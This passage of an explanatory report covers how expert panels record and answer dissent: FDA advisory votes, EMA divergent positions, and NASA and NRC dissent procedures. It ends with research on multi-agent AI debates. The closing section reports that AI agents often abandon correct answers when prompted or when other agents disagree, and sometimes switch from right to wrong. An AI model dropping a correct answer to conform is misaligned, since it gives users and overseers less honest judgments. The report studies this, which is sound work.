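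The UK Government (2026) replied to Hallett's report in March. It promised to refresh its register of experts, aiming to draw on more disciplines and institutions, and to try to publish SAGE's minutes as soon as practicable in future emergencies. The reply covers her 19 formal recommendations, none of which concerns recording minority views, and does not mention the subject. The government has passed her other findings to its policy teams but has not publicly committed to including dissenting opinions in SAGE's minutes.

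## Votes and divergent positions in drug regulation

SAGE's minutes did not show whether anyone disagreed with the agreed text. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug may be sold in the United States, takes advice much more openly. When it consults outside experts, the panel members usually vote in public, and each can then explain their vote aloud.

The panel can outvote one of its members, and the agency can later overrule the panel. The outvoted member's reasons are in the meeting transcript, but the agency's reasons for rejecting the panel's advice may be much harder to find.

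### How a panel reaches its vote

The FDA has more than 30 advisory committees, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the GAO, the US government's audit office. The agency consults them on only some drugs, mostly those that are controversial or whose evidence is hard to judge. Urfalino and Costa (2010) explain in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* that a committee normally has 11 members. One represents consumers, and another represents the drug industry and cannot vote. The FDA often adds specialists for a particular meeting.

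Meetings usually last a day and follow a standard order:

1. Beforehand, the FDA and the company send the members briefing papers. The FDA also writes the questions, usually about whether the drug works, whether it is safe and whether its benefits outweigh its risks.
2. At the meeting, both sides present their analysis and answer the members' questions. Members of the public can speak too.
3. The members discuss each question. The chair should draw out everyone's views, including those of members who cannot vote, and clear up any confusion about the wording.
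4. The members all vote at the same moment: yes, no or abstain.
5. The committee reads each member's name and vote into the public record.
6. Members explain their votes.

The FDA later publishes a transcript of several hundred pages.

The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) rejects secret ballots because each opinion should be "clearly understood and identified with that expert". Panel members can face outside pressure, as judges in Luxembourg can, and some have worked for drug companies. But Urfalino and Costa found that even the agency's critics took public voting for granted. Those critics wanted to see whether experts with ties to a company had voted for its drug.

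Members' spoken reasons supply some of what a yes-or-no vote leaves out. A member who votes yes after much hesitation counts the same as one who has no doubts. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* examines how often members of the cancer panel described the choice as difficult when they explained their votes. The explanations can also reveal voting mistakes. In 2016 a panel voted 8–5 against a form of early approval for eteplirsen, a muscular dystrophy drug, but one member then said he had meant to vote in favour (BioWorld, 2019), which would have made the vote 7–6.

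### Why members stopped voting in turn

Until mid-2007, panel members usually voted one after another, each giving reasons before the next one voted, so early votes could influence later ones. Suppose the first four members vote yes. The fifth has mild doubts but assumes that four colleagues can't all have missed something, and votes yes too. The sixth now sees five yes votes, although the fifth added no new judgement. Economists call this herding, and it can produce a large majority from a few independent opinions.

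The FDA also worried that, under the old method, a member explaining a vote could reinterpret the question, so that members who voted later were answering a slightly different one.

The reform also followed a scandal. In February 2005 a panel voted narrowly in favour of two controversial painkillers, Vioxx and Bextra, and The New York Times found that 10 of its 32 members had financial ties to drug companies. Critics suspected that conformity on the panels helped the industry. Of 38 votes that Urfalino and Costa collected, 17 were unanimous.

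Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the switch to simultaneous voting to estimate how often panelists herded. They estimated that about half of the panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Only 9% of the votes cast in turn were herd votes, presumably because earlier votes often agreed with the member's own view or were too mixed to outweigh it. Temporary members were more likely to follow others than regular ones.

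Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions* describes research by Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou, who think herding is only part of the explanation. Their paper, *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, covers 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. Unanimous votes fell from about 45% of questions to 26% after the change to simultaneous voting. Adjusting for differences between the meetings and their members reduced the estimated fall, to 32%.

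Chan and Markou argue that members prepare differently when they know they must vote without seeing anyone else's vote. A member who can wait for colleagues to explain themselves has less reason to question them during the discussion. To test this, they used software that places words with similar meanings close together, and measured how widely the words in each transcript were spread. The discussions covered a broader range of subjects after the change in voting procedure, and this accounted for just over half of the fall in unanimity. Members also directed more of their questions at one another, and speaking time became more even.

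To see whether disagreement improves the advice, Chan and Markou checked what happened to drugs that a panel had recommended and the FDA had approved. A boxed warning is the most serious safety warning on an American drug label.

| What happened after approval | Members voted in turn | Members voted at once |
|---|---|---|
| Drug left the market because of safety or poor efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
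| Drug approved without a boxed warning later got one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Existing boxed warning became stricter | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The panels recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they had not simply become stricter. But newer drugs have had less time for problems to emerge, and when Chan and Markou allowed for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant. Every committee also switched at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and the FDA was tightening its rules on conflicts of interest in the same period. The results held up when Chan and Markou adjusted for conflicts of interest and looked only at the three years on either side of the change, but some other cause is still possible.

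*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, an older study of the panel for heart devices, examined split votes between 1997 and 2005 and found that members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to be in the minority. Simple herding would have the opposite effect. The pattern also appeared when members voted simultaneously, so simultaneous voting doesn't remove every effect of speaking order.

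Discussion still seems worthwhile. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, estimate that it makes FDA panels significantly more accurate. Chan and Markou's advice is to "share information, but suppress sharing of judgments" until everyone has voted. Agents in a multi-agent debate usually see each other's answers before they vote, which encourages them to conform. A program could instead share only the evidence each agent found. In the insurance example, all five agents would then see the line about corrosion before voting, but not each other's judgments of whether it mattered.

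### How often the agency follows the panel

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined the drug panels that met from 2010 to 2021. By November 2022 the FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88%. For drugs seeking their first approval, the match was much closer after a positive vote than after a negative one:

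| Panel's vote on a first approval | FDA's action matched after one year | FDA's action matched by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

(The last column leaves out eight votes that a later panel vote replaced.)

The FDA ignores its panels' warnings less often than the 67% suggests. Within a year of the vote, it had approved only 8 of the 66 drugs that panels had opposed. For drugs that were approved, the median wait was 700 days after a negative vote and 74 days after a positive one. Companies with the longer wait could have produced new evidence in that time, which might have changed the panel's mind.

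The FDA reconvened a panel after a negative vote for only six drugs, and all six panels then voted in favour. We can't infer from six cases how the other panels would have voted a second time, especially if the agency tends to reconvene panels when the new evidence is good.

An earlier study seems to contradict these results. Audrey Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined 376 meetings on drugs, devices and other products from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the panel's advice in 22% of cases, and was stricter than the panel in three-quarters of those. Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, counts 62 stricter decisions and 21 looser ones.

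Most of the conflict disappears if we compare the studies over the same period. Audrey Zhang and colleagues followed each vote for one year. At one year, the figures from Daval and colleagues also show a cautious agency, which had held back 22 drugs that panels supported and approved 8 that they opposed. By November 2022, the number held back despite support had fallen to 5, and the number approved despite opposition had risen to 20. In the earlier study, too, the FDA later approved 29 of the 48 new products it had at first held back. The agency seems to be slower than its panels, partly because it can ask a company for more data and wait for the answer, while a panel has to vote on the day it meets.

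The health policy scholar Genevieve Kanter interpreted the later figures differently. In a commentary quoted in *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* (Craven, 2023), she suggested that the FDA had been "looking for reasons to approve drugs". Her suggestion fits the long-run pattern but is hard to reconcile with the 22 drugs still awaiting approval a year after a panel had backed them.

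The FDA was much less likely to follow advice about the safety of products already on sale. It departed from the panel's advice in 13 of the 27 safety votes that Audrey Zhang and colleagues studied, and in 12 of those it did less than the panel wanted. Zhang suggested to BioWorld that the agency may avoid new action of any kind to protect its credibility.

### What a split vote is worth to the agency

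The size of a panel's majority helps predict whether the FDA will follow its recommendation. Audrey Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA disagreed with panels more often when they were divided, and Chan and Markou report that the agency followed 97.4% of unanimous recommendations and 81.8% of majority ones.

The studies can't show whether the dissenters persuaded the FDA. Dissenters may have done so in some cases, since agency staff hear their reasons and can follow them up. But weak or conflicting evidence would both divide a panel and make the FDA hesitate, even if nobody at the agency paid attention to the minority.

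When the FDA agrees with a unanimous panel, that doesn't prove the panel influenced it either. Daval and colleagues point out that the experts may have predicted what the agency was going to do anyway, or that the agency may have organised the meeting to favour the decision it wanted. To measure the panel's influence, we would need to know what the FDA would have decided without it. That is easier to find out for AI panels, because a developer can show the minority report to some users but not others and compare their decisions.

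### Fewer panels, then a partial return

In 2025 the FDA went against its panels' votes in three of seven cases, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved the drugs Zusduri and Blenrep after negative votes and rejected SI-6603 after a positive one. From 2020 to 2024, the FDA had gone against its panels 16% of the time.

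Three departures in seven cases is weak evidence of a change in policy. If the true rate were still 16%, three or more would happen by chance about 9% of the time. The fall in the number of meetings, from an average of 12 a year in 2021–2024, is clearer. George Tidmarsh, then the head of the FDA's drug centre, said in September 2025 that he didn't think panels on individual drugs were needed. He later appeared to soften this view and resigned in November, but by then the meetings had stopped.

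The agency also tried less formal "expert panels" that year, on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone therapy for menopause. Critics called them one-sided. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research charity, told BioSpace that the organisers seemed not to want "any real difference of opinion". Even a public discussion with a complete transcript will include little dissent if the organisers invite only people who agree.

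The regular panels returned on 30 April 2026, when one met to consider two AstraZeneca cancer applications, as BioSpace had announced in *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* (2026). In June, a panel unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had declined to review earlier in the year (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*).

A vote in July was more contentious. Narrow majorities of an FDA panel supported letting specialised pharmacies make four peptides that the agency had restricted three years earlier because of safety concerns (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). The panel was voting on a list of permitted ingredients, not on whether to approve a drug. FDA staff had already raised concerns about conflicts of interest on the panel, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. Peter Pitts, a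 former FDA official who oversaw the committees, told BioSpace that filling every seat is different from "having the right people in those seats".

It is hard to predict how the FDA will use its panels next. Marty Makary resigned as commissioner in May, and his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, resigned effective 4 December. Bascom and Cooper (2026) report in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* that Sara Brenner is taking over, which makes her the third person to lead the agency this year.

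### Aducanumab: the panel voted on a different question

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed certain to fail. The company then analysed a fuller set of data and found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined slightly more slowly than those on placebo, while the other trial still showed no benefit.

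In November 2020 the FDA asked a panel whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven members said no, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021.

The FDA approved aducanumab through a different route, accelerated approval, without claiming that the panel had misjudged the trial. This route allows the agency to approve a drug for a serious disease because of an effect on a biological measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The FDA based its decision on the drug's reduction of amyloid. The panel had not voted on whether that reduction was sufficient for approval, and an FDA official had told members at the meeting that the agency was not using amyloid to predict benefit.

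The near-unanimous vote was therefore strong evidence about a question that no longer determined the approval. The FDA could have called the panel back to vote on the new question, though this would have caused some delay. It published an explanation that acknowledged the panel's view, but only when it announced the approval, so the members could not respond before the decision.

Three members resigned in protest. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues, so he had a personal stake in the subject, though anyone can check the study's counts against the public records they came from. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, restricted its coverage of the drug, and Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling it.

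The same thing could easily happen with an AI panel. Suppose the insurer's agents vote 5–0 that the policy doesn't cover the leak, and the manager then decides to pay as a goodwill gesture. The agents' vote doesn't count against that decision, because nobody asked them about goodwill. A report that gives the exact question along with the vote would make this clear.

### Eteplirsen: a written appeal and a written reply

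The best-documented disagreement over eteplirsen took place inside the FDA. The drug treats some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, whose muscles waste away for lack of a protein called dystrophin. Its main trial had only 12 patients. In April 2016 the agency's advisory panel voted 7–3 against full approval, with three abstentions, and 8–5 against accelerated approval, including one vote that a member cast by mistake.

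Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, decided to grant accelerated approval despite the panel's vote. The agency's scientific staff also objected, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm*. Ellis Unger, who headed the office responsible for the review, appealed against her decision in writing through the FDA's internal dispute process.

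Unger's appeal focused on the size of the effect. Patients averaged 0.9% of the normal level of dystrophin after about three and a half years of treatment. In a newer trial, the average rose from 0.16% to 0.44% after 48 weeks. Nobody had shown that such small amounts helped patients, and Unger warned that the FDA would be approving a "scientifically elegant placebo". Woodcock thought that even a small increase might help, and that the agency should be flexible about a rare, fatal disease with no good treatment.

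A review board considered the appeal. Its chair, the acting chief scientist Luciana Borio, shared Unger's doubts about the evidence. The commissioner, Robert Califf, had the final decision and wrote in September 2016 that he would defer to Woodcock's judgement. The FDA approved the drug a few days later and published the appeal, the board's report and Califf's reply. The drug's label stated that a clinical benefit had not been established.

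Unger lost, but doctors and insurers could read his argument, check the dystrophin figures and see who had disagreed. The process also gave him a reply before the drug went on sale, which the aducanumab panel never got. Califf's reply rested largely on Woodcock's authority to make the decision and did not settle whether so little dystrophin could help a patient, so requiring a reply to a dissent doesn't guarantee that the reply will address its main point.

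The FDA's dispute guidance, updated in 2021, lets its scientists start a formal dispute in writing and appeal against the result, but each of the agency's centres decides whether to adopt the recommended practices. NASA and the US nuclear regulator give their engineers a more formal right to an answer. The FDA's outside advisers have no equivalent process. In a survey of more than 400 of them, cited by the Federation of American Scientists, 94% agreed that the agency should have a process for explaining decisions that go against a panel's advice.

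### Divergent positions in Europe

The European Medicines Agency's main committee for human medicines recommended refusing both drugs, eteplirsen in 2018 and aducanumab in 2021. Each EU country appoints a member of the committee. The committee sends its opinion to the European Commission, which makes the legally binding decision.

EU Regulation 726/2004 requires the European Medicines Agency's committees to try to reach a scientific consensus. If they fail, the opinion must contain the majority's position and the "divergent positions, with the grounds on which they are based". The agency appends the divergent positions to its public assessment report on the medicine, with the names of the members who signed them.

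A divergent position is close to a minority report as defined at the start, because the dissenters write their own reasons, which appear with the majority's conclusion. An FDA panelist's reasons may be just as good, but a reader has to find them in a transcript of several hundred pages.

The weight-loss drug Mysimba is a useful example because later evidence could check the dissenters' concerns. It combines naltrexone, which treats addiction, with bupropion, an antidepressant that also helps people stop smoking. In December 2014 a majority of the committee recommended approval. The dissenters thought the weight loss was too modest to justify the uncertainty about the drug's psychiatric effects and its long-term effects on the heart. France's medicines agency also made its opposition public.

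The majority knew that the drug's effects on the heart were uncertain, but considered the evidence so far reassuring enough for approval and wanted the company to carry out a further study. The two sides largely agreed about what was unknown and disagreed about whether patients should be able to take the drug in the meantime, which the Commission could not have learned from a vote count alone.

The Commission authorised Mysimba in March 2015, as the majority had recommended. The divergent position had no visible effect on that decision. It may have influenced the committee earlier, by strengthening the case for the heart study, but the published documents don't show whether it did. Under the regulation, the Commission must give a detailed explanation if it departs from the agency's opinion, but it has no similar duty to answer the minority when it follows the majority.

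The Commission can question a recommendation before accepting it. In January 2025 it asked the committee to look again at lecanemab, another Alzheimer's drug, which the committee had first rejected and then recommended for a narrower group of patients. The Commission asked about new safety information and whether the planned precautions were clear enough. The committee confirmed its recommendation, and the Commission authorised the drug in April.

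The dissenters' question about Mysimba stayed open for a decade. In March 2025 the committee finished a new review and concluded that the drug's benefits still outweighed its risks. It found no heart safety concern for up to a year of treatment, but too little evidence about longer use. It told doctors to reassess patients every year. The review confirmed that the minority had identified a real gap in the evidence, though it did not prove that they had been right to oppose the drug.

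## Dissents that must be answered: NASA and the US nuclear regulator

At NASA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an employee who objects through the official channel can require a senior manager to decide on the objection and give reasons. The European Commission, by contrast, did not have to answer the dissenters on Mysimba.

### Three choices at NASA

NASA strengthened its dissent procedure after the space shuttle Columbia broke apart in 2003, killing its crew of seven. The accident investigation board wanted engineers to be able to challenge a project without depending on it for money. Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023) explain in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* that NASA applied this idea to all its projects. Senior specialists in engineering, safety and health now have their own funding and reporting lines, and they guide dissenters through the process.

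Under the current policy, which NASA (2023) set out in its governance handbook, a team member can agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a "formal dissent". A formal dissent goes through these steps:

1. The dissenter asks for the objection to go on record and through the formal process.
2. The two sides together establish the facts they agree on, then set out each side's position, reasons and recommendation.
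3. They present the dispute together to the next level of management, which decides.
4. A dissenter who is not satisfied can appeal level by level, as far as the Administrator, who runs NASA.
5. A manager who rejects the dissent along the way must explain why to the dissenter and to the managers above.

The joint statement of facts is the most useful part. In the insurance example, all five agents would accept that the plumber's report mentions old corrosion. They would disagree only about whether the corrosion proves a slow leak, so the claims manager could go straight to that question.

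People who disagree but support the decision don't have to record their disagreement, so a manager who receives no formal dissents can't tell whether everyone agreed. NASA has also set a high bar for objecting. An older NASA guide, *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, warned staff that a dissenting opinion was "a big deal".

In 2020 a NASA team proposed that each of the agency's centres settle its own dissents. According to a memo from NASA (2020), the leadership refused because staff would have lost the right to take a dissent to the Administrator. Instead, a centre's director can now send an urgent case straight to headquarters. Each centre must also keep a list of its dissents and report each one at least two levels above the original decision.

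The same memo changed the name from "dissenting opinion" to "formal dissent", because "opinion" implied that an objection could rest on something other than data. It is hard to base a dissent on data when the complaint is that nobody has run the right test.

### Two procedures at the nuclear regulator

The NRC has one procedure for drafts and another for positions it has already adopted.

| | Non-concurrence | Differing professional opinion |
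|---|---|---|
| What it challenges | A draft document | An established position |
| Who may file | Employees who helped write or review the draft | Almost any employee or contractor |
| Who answers | Managers who approve the document | The head of an office or region, or a deputy, after a panel reports |
| What a dissenter can do next | File a differing professional opinion | Appeal to the agency's top manager or its commissioners (employees only) |
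| Publication | If the dissenter asks and management agrees | If the dissenter asks and management agrees |

NRC (2023) describes the second procedure. The employee explains the objection on a form, along with what might happen if the agency ignores it, and can suggest panel members. The agency then appoints a panel, normally of three people, including one of the employee's suggestions. Panel members should have no authority over the employee and, where possible, no part in the disputed position. The panel agrees with the employee on a short summary of the issues, investigates and writes a report. The responsible manager doesn't have to follow the report but must send the employee a written decision with reasons.

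Agreeing on the summary first makes the panel and the manager less likely to address different questions, as happened with aducanumab. It also limits the review, since the employee normally has to raise any new issue separately.

The NRC does not have to publish the result, and management decides what to release. An early draft of the policy, *Proposed policy and procedures for differing professional opinions*, would have made every objection public along with the agency's final response.

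When NRC staff send the commissioners a document that is the subject of a differing professional opinion, they must attach the case file. But the manager who signs the document can choose whether to mention the opinion in it, so a commissioner who skips the attachments could miss the dissent.

### How often dissents change decisions

Neither agency appears to publish how often a dissent changed a decision. The closest evidence is a small survey by the nuclear regulator (NRC, 2014). Its employees filed 28 differing professional opinions in the decade from 2004, and it surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there. All nine who replied said that managers had heard their views, and seven said that the process had added value to the final decision. A dissent could add value without changing the outcome, however, and the survey missed filers who had left the agency, perhaps because of how it had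 treated them.

Four years later, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review, collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures. The agency's tracking data confirmed that the process was slow but could not confirm or refute the other concerns. The people Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep both procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal reply. Even without changing decisions, such a procedure might improve safety if managers drafted more carefully because they knew staff could file a dissent. But without a record of changed decisions, the agency can't tell whether its replies do more than acknowledge staff concerns.

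### Fear of retaliation

In the agency-wide survey that the NRC reported in 2014, 15% of employees were unwilling to file a differing professional opinion. When asked whether filing one could affect their careers, 18% were worried and 46% were unsure, so at most 36% were confident that filing was safe.

Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey of people who had objected. Three-quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, 25% thought they had missed a promotion and 25% reported verbal abuse. These percentages match six, five, two and two people out of eight, so the group may have been very small. But the agency's inspector general substantiated several of the claims about performance reviews.

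The NRC later studied reprisal against employees who raise concerns. It released the study to Dave Lochbaum, a critic at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). The study found that perceptions of reprisal may stop employees from raising concerns, but that the data did not conclusively show reprisal to be pervasive. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018), Lochbaum pointed to a 2015 survey in which only 68% of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation.

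The two sides disagree less than they seem to. According to the study, some employees may wrongly believe they have suffered reprisals, but the belief still matters. Fear keeps people quiet whether or not it is justified, so the agency's records show more agreement than there was.

The procedures were still causing concern in June 2025, when former commissioners, senior leaders and staff held a workshop on the agency's culture. One of its four sessions covered how to improve the procedures, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025).

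### The Artemis II heat shield

A recent dispute at NASA shows how hard it can be to tell whether an agency has really answered its critics. The heat shield on NASA's Orion capsule is made of blocks of Avcoat, a material that should char and wear away evenly during re-entry. When Orion returned from Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022, engineers found that chunks of the shield had broken off. They concluded that gas had built up inside the Avcoat because it wasn't permeable enough.

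The shield for Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts, was even less permeable, and NASA had already attached it to the capsule. NASA (2024) announced in December that it would fly the shield as built and change the re-entry path to protect it.

Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the independent team that reviewed the investigation, had serious doubts about flying with a crew. Wattles reports in *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home* that Olivas dropped his doubts only after a three-hour meeting at NASA headquarters on 8 January 2026, more than a year after the announcement.

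Charlie Camarda, a heat shield expert and former astronaut, attended the same meeting and was not persuaded. He writes in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that the review team's leader had ruled out dissenting opinions early and required total agreement on the team's report. He adds that one member at first said he would not fly on Artemis II and later changed his mind. If Camarda is right about the leader's rule, the lack of a written dissent is poor evidence that the members agreed.

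Jared Isaacman, NASA's new Administrator, said he had called the meeting to gauge dissenting opinions. By Camarda's account, Isaacman opened it by declaring the decision final, and Camarda was not allowed to present his case. Isaacman said afterwards that the meeting had "only reaffirmed" his confidence in NASA's engineers.

Camarda got answers to some of his objections, though partly from Olivas and through the press. The replies below come from Wattles and from Krishna's *Artemis II's last test* (2026).

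| Camarda's objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| NASA's computer model cannot predict how cracks grow. | Olivas agreed, but noted that the model matched laboratory tests and reproduced the conditions that cracked the Artemis I shield. |
| NASA does not fully understand the physics of the damage. | Olivas agreed, but NASA's analysis found that the structure underneath would protect the crew even if a whole block came off. |
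| About 40–45% of the medium and large chunks came off in the first burst of heating, so a new path would do little. | NASA's Orion manager expected some loss, but less than on Artemis I, because of the new path. |

The last reply repeats NASA's conclusion without addressing Camarda's figure. A joint statement of facts would have shown whether NASA's engineers accepted the figure and, if so, why they still expected the new path to work. But NASA designed that procedure for members of its own teams, and Camarda had left the agency in 2019.

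NASA also argued that changing how it made the Avcoat blocks would introduce new uncertainties. Its managers agreed unanimously to launch on 1 April 2026, and the four astronauts returned safely that month.

### What a safe landing can show

The safe landing is weak evidence about who was right, because it was also likely by most of the critics' estimates. Camarda himself expected the crew to return safely. Ed Pope, a heat shield engineer who took no part in NASA's investigation, said in Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate* that the mission would probably succeed, but put the risk of heat shield failure between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50.

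Suppose we thought before the flight that those two figures were equally likely to be the true risk. A safe return had an 80% chance if the risk was 1 in 5, and a 98% chance if it was 1 in 50. After the landing, the probability that the risk was 1 in 5 falls from 50% to

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.98) = 45%.

Bringing it below 5% would take 15 safe flights in a row. NASA won't get that many, because it plans to make the shields for later missions differently. Even a risk of 1 in 50 might have justified waiting for a better shield, depending on how much delay NASA was willing to accept.

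Camarda mainly feared that a safe flight would convince NASA that its way of making decisions was sound. Olivas agreed that the agency sometimes mistakes luck for skill. In the early 1980s NASA estimated the chance of a deadly shuttle failure at about 1 in 100,000, but it lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

Camarda thought the new path would do little to stop chunks breaking off the shield, while NASA expected a clear improvement. The condition of the recovered shield is therefore a better test of their disagreement than the landing. A dissent is easier to check later if it includes a prediction like these as well as a warning of disaster.

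### What a duty to answer adds, and how it fails

When the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on Iraq's aluminium tubes, nobody had to reply. A duty to answer makes at least one person with authority consider the objection and commit to a reason for rejecting it. The dissenter can then challenge that reason on appeal, and later readers can check whether it proved correct.

The main drawback is delay. The NRC aims to decide on a differing professional opinion within 135 business days and on an appeal within another 77, about ten months in total. (If users of AI advice had a similar duty to answer dissents, they would usually have to do it within minutes.) At NASA, Hyde and colleagues complain that even the threat of a formal dissent can delay a project. But they find that the most common problem is that people keep arguing after a decision without anyone filing a formal dissent,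 which would settle the matter.

When a dissent is filed also affects whether the answer to it is a formality. A manager who accepts a non-concurrence only has to change a draft, but one who accepts a differing professional opinion has to admit that the agency's official position was wrong. Isaacman would have had to reverse a decision NASA had announced 13 months earlier.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* objects that a dissenter can nominate only one member of the review panel, which has at least three, so sympathetic members will never be in the majority. Letting dissenters choose most of the panel would create the opposite bias, but the agency could bring in an outside reviewer.

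Dissenters also have nobody higher in the agency to appeal to if they object to the leadership's own policy. In July 2025 more than 280 current and former NASA employees sent a letter of formal dissent about "rapid and wasteful changes" to Sean Duffy, who led the agency as interim administrator. The administration dismissed their objections, according to FLYING, an aviation magazine.

Finally, a manager can reply without addressing the dissenter's argument, as the FDA's commissioner largely did in the eteplirsen appeal. A stricter rule would require the manager to state the main objection in words the dissenter accepts, and then to concede the objection, give evidence against it, or explain why the decision is right even if the objection is true. NASA's analysis of a missing Avcoat block was this last kind of answer, and it helped persuade Olivas even though he still thought Camarda was right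 about the gaps in the physics.

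## What happens to a minority position when AI agents debate

A duty to respond to objections works only if somebody raises one. AI agents often abandon a correct answer once they see other agents disagree, so by the end of a debate there may be no objection left.

### How often the outvoted agent is right

As He and colleagues found, an outvoted agent is right about a quarter of the time, but that is an average over six public tests. Their three small models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, split 2–1 in the final vote on 686 of 1,754 questions (39%), and the outvoted agent was right in 175 of those splits (25.5%). The rate varied a great deal between tests:

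| Test | 2–1 splits | Outvoted agent right |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 115 | 47% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 33 | 42% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76 | 28% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 76 | 21% |
| MMLU-STEM (science and engineering) | 236 | 21% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 150 | 14% |

A reader who knew only the overall average would give too little weight to a dissent about everyday knowledge and too much to one about pronouns. The rate for an insurer's claims could differ from both, and could change with newer models.

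The agents' instructions may also have produced some of the splits. He and colleagues told one agent to act as a "rigorous auditor" that resists conformity and another to act as an "intuitive challenger".

### When to overturn a vote

A rule that sided with the minority only when it was right would have raised the group's accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%. To capture some of that gain, He and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples with known answers. It uses 22 features of the debate log:

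- Ten describe how the agents argued, such as whether the outvoted agent kept its position throughout, how often each side added new arguments, and how many endorsements each side's reasoning received.
- Four describe the votes, such as how many different answers the agents gave at the start and at the end.
- Eight come from another model, GPT-4o, which reads the log without knowing the correct answer. It scores each side's reasoning from 1 to 5, for example, and counts the agents that switched sides without a real reason.

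The classifier turns these features into a probability that the minority is right. It overturns the vote only if the probability exceeds a threshold, which ranged from 0.60 for school maths to 0.94 for pronouns. The researchers compared it with two simpler methods:

| Method | Votes rightly overturned | Votes wrongly overturned | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 |
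| Let GPT-4o read the debate and decide | 70 | 94 | −1.4 |
| Classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 |

The classifier was right in 39 of the 48 cases where it intervened, or 81.2%, but it missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the minority was right. The 81.2% is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same results they reported. With one threshold for all six tests, the gain in accuracy falls to 1.1 points. The sample of 48 cases is also small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 90%.

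Using GPT-4o as a judge gave worse results than always accepting the majority's answer. He et al. attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debating models. Shared errors are common enough to make this plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. GPT-4o overturned 164 votes, and the minority was right in 43% of them, compared with 25.5% of all splits. It was therefore better than chance at spotting correct minorities, but overturning votes improves accuracy only if the minority is right more than half the time. Unlike the classifier, GPT-4o had no threshold designed to prevent harmful interventions. A fairer test would have let it intervene only when it was very confident.

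Checking a vote is justified at a much lower chance of error than overturning it. If the two outvoted agents in the insurance example had a 25% chance of being right, that would be too low for the claims manager to adopt their answer, but high enough to justify spending a minute on the plumber's report.

### Why agents change their answers

These figures cover only minorities that lasted until the final vote. Many disappear earlier, though not necessarily because the other agents persuaded them. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasion was the cause, using five copies of GPT-4o. They took 1,040 multiple-choice questions on which the copies had disagreed and followed all 5,200 first answers. Each copy then answered again in three separate trials. In one it received only a request to reconsider, in another it also saw the other copies' answers,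 and in the third it saw their reasoning too.

In 37% of cases, the agent changed its answer when it was only asked to reconsider. In 29% of the cases where it kept its answer, it adopted another agent's answer after seeing the answers without reasons. In a smaller group of cases, it switched only after seeing the reasoning.

| What it took to change the answer | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
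|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request to reconsider | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Other agents' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Other agents' reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

More than half of these changes needed no influence from other agents. The last row comes closest to persuasion, but slightly more of those agents switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right. They may not be typical, because they had already resisted the request and the bare answers.

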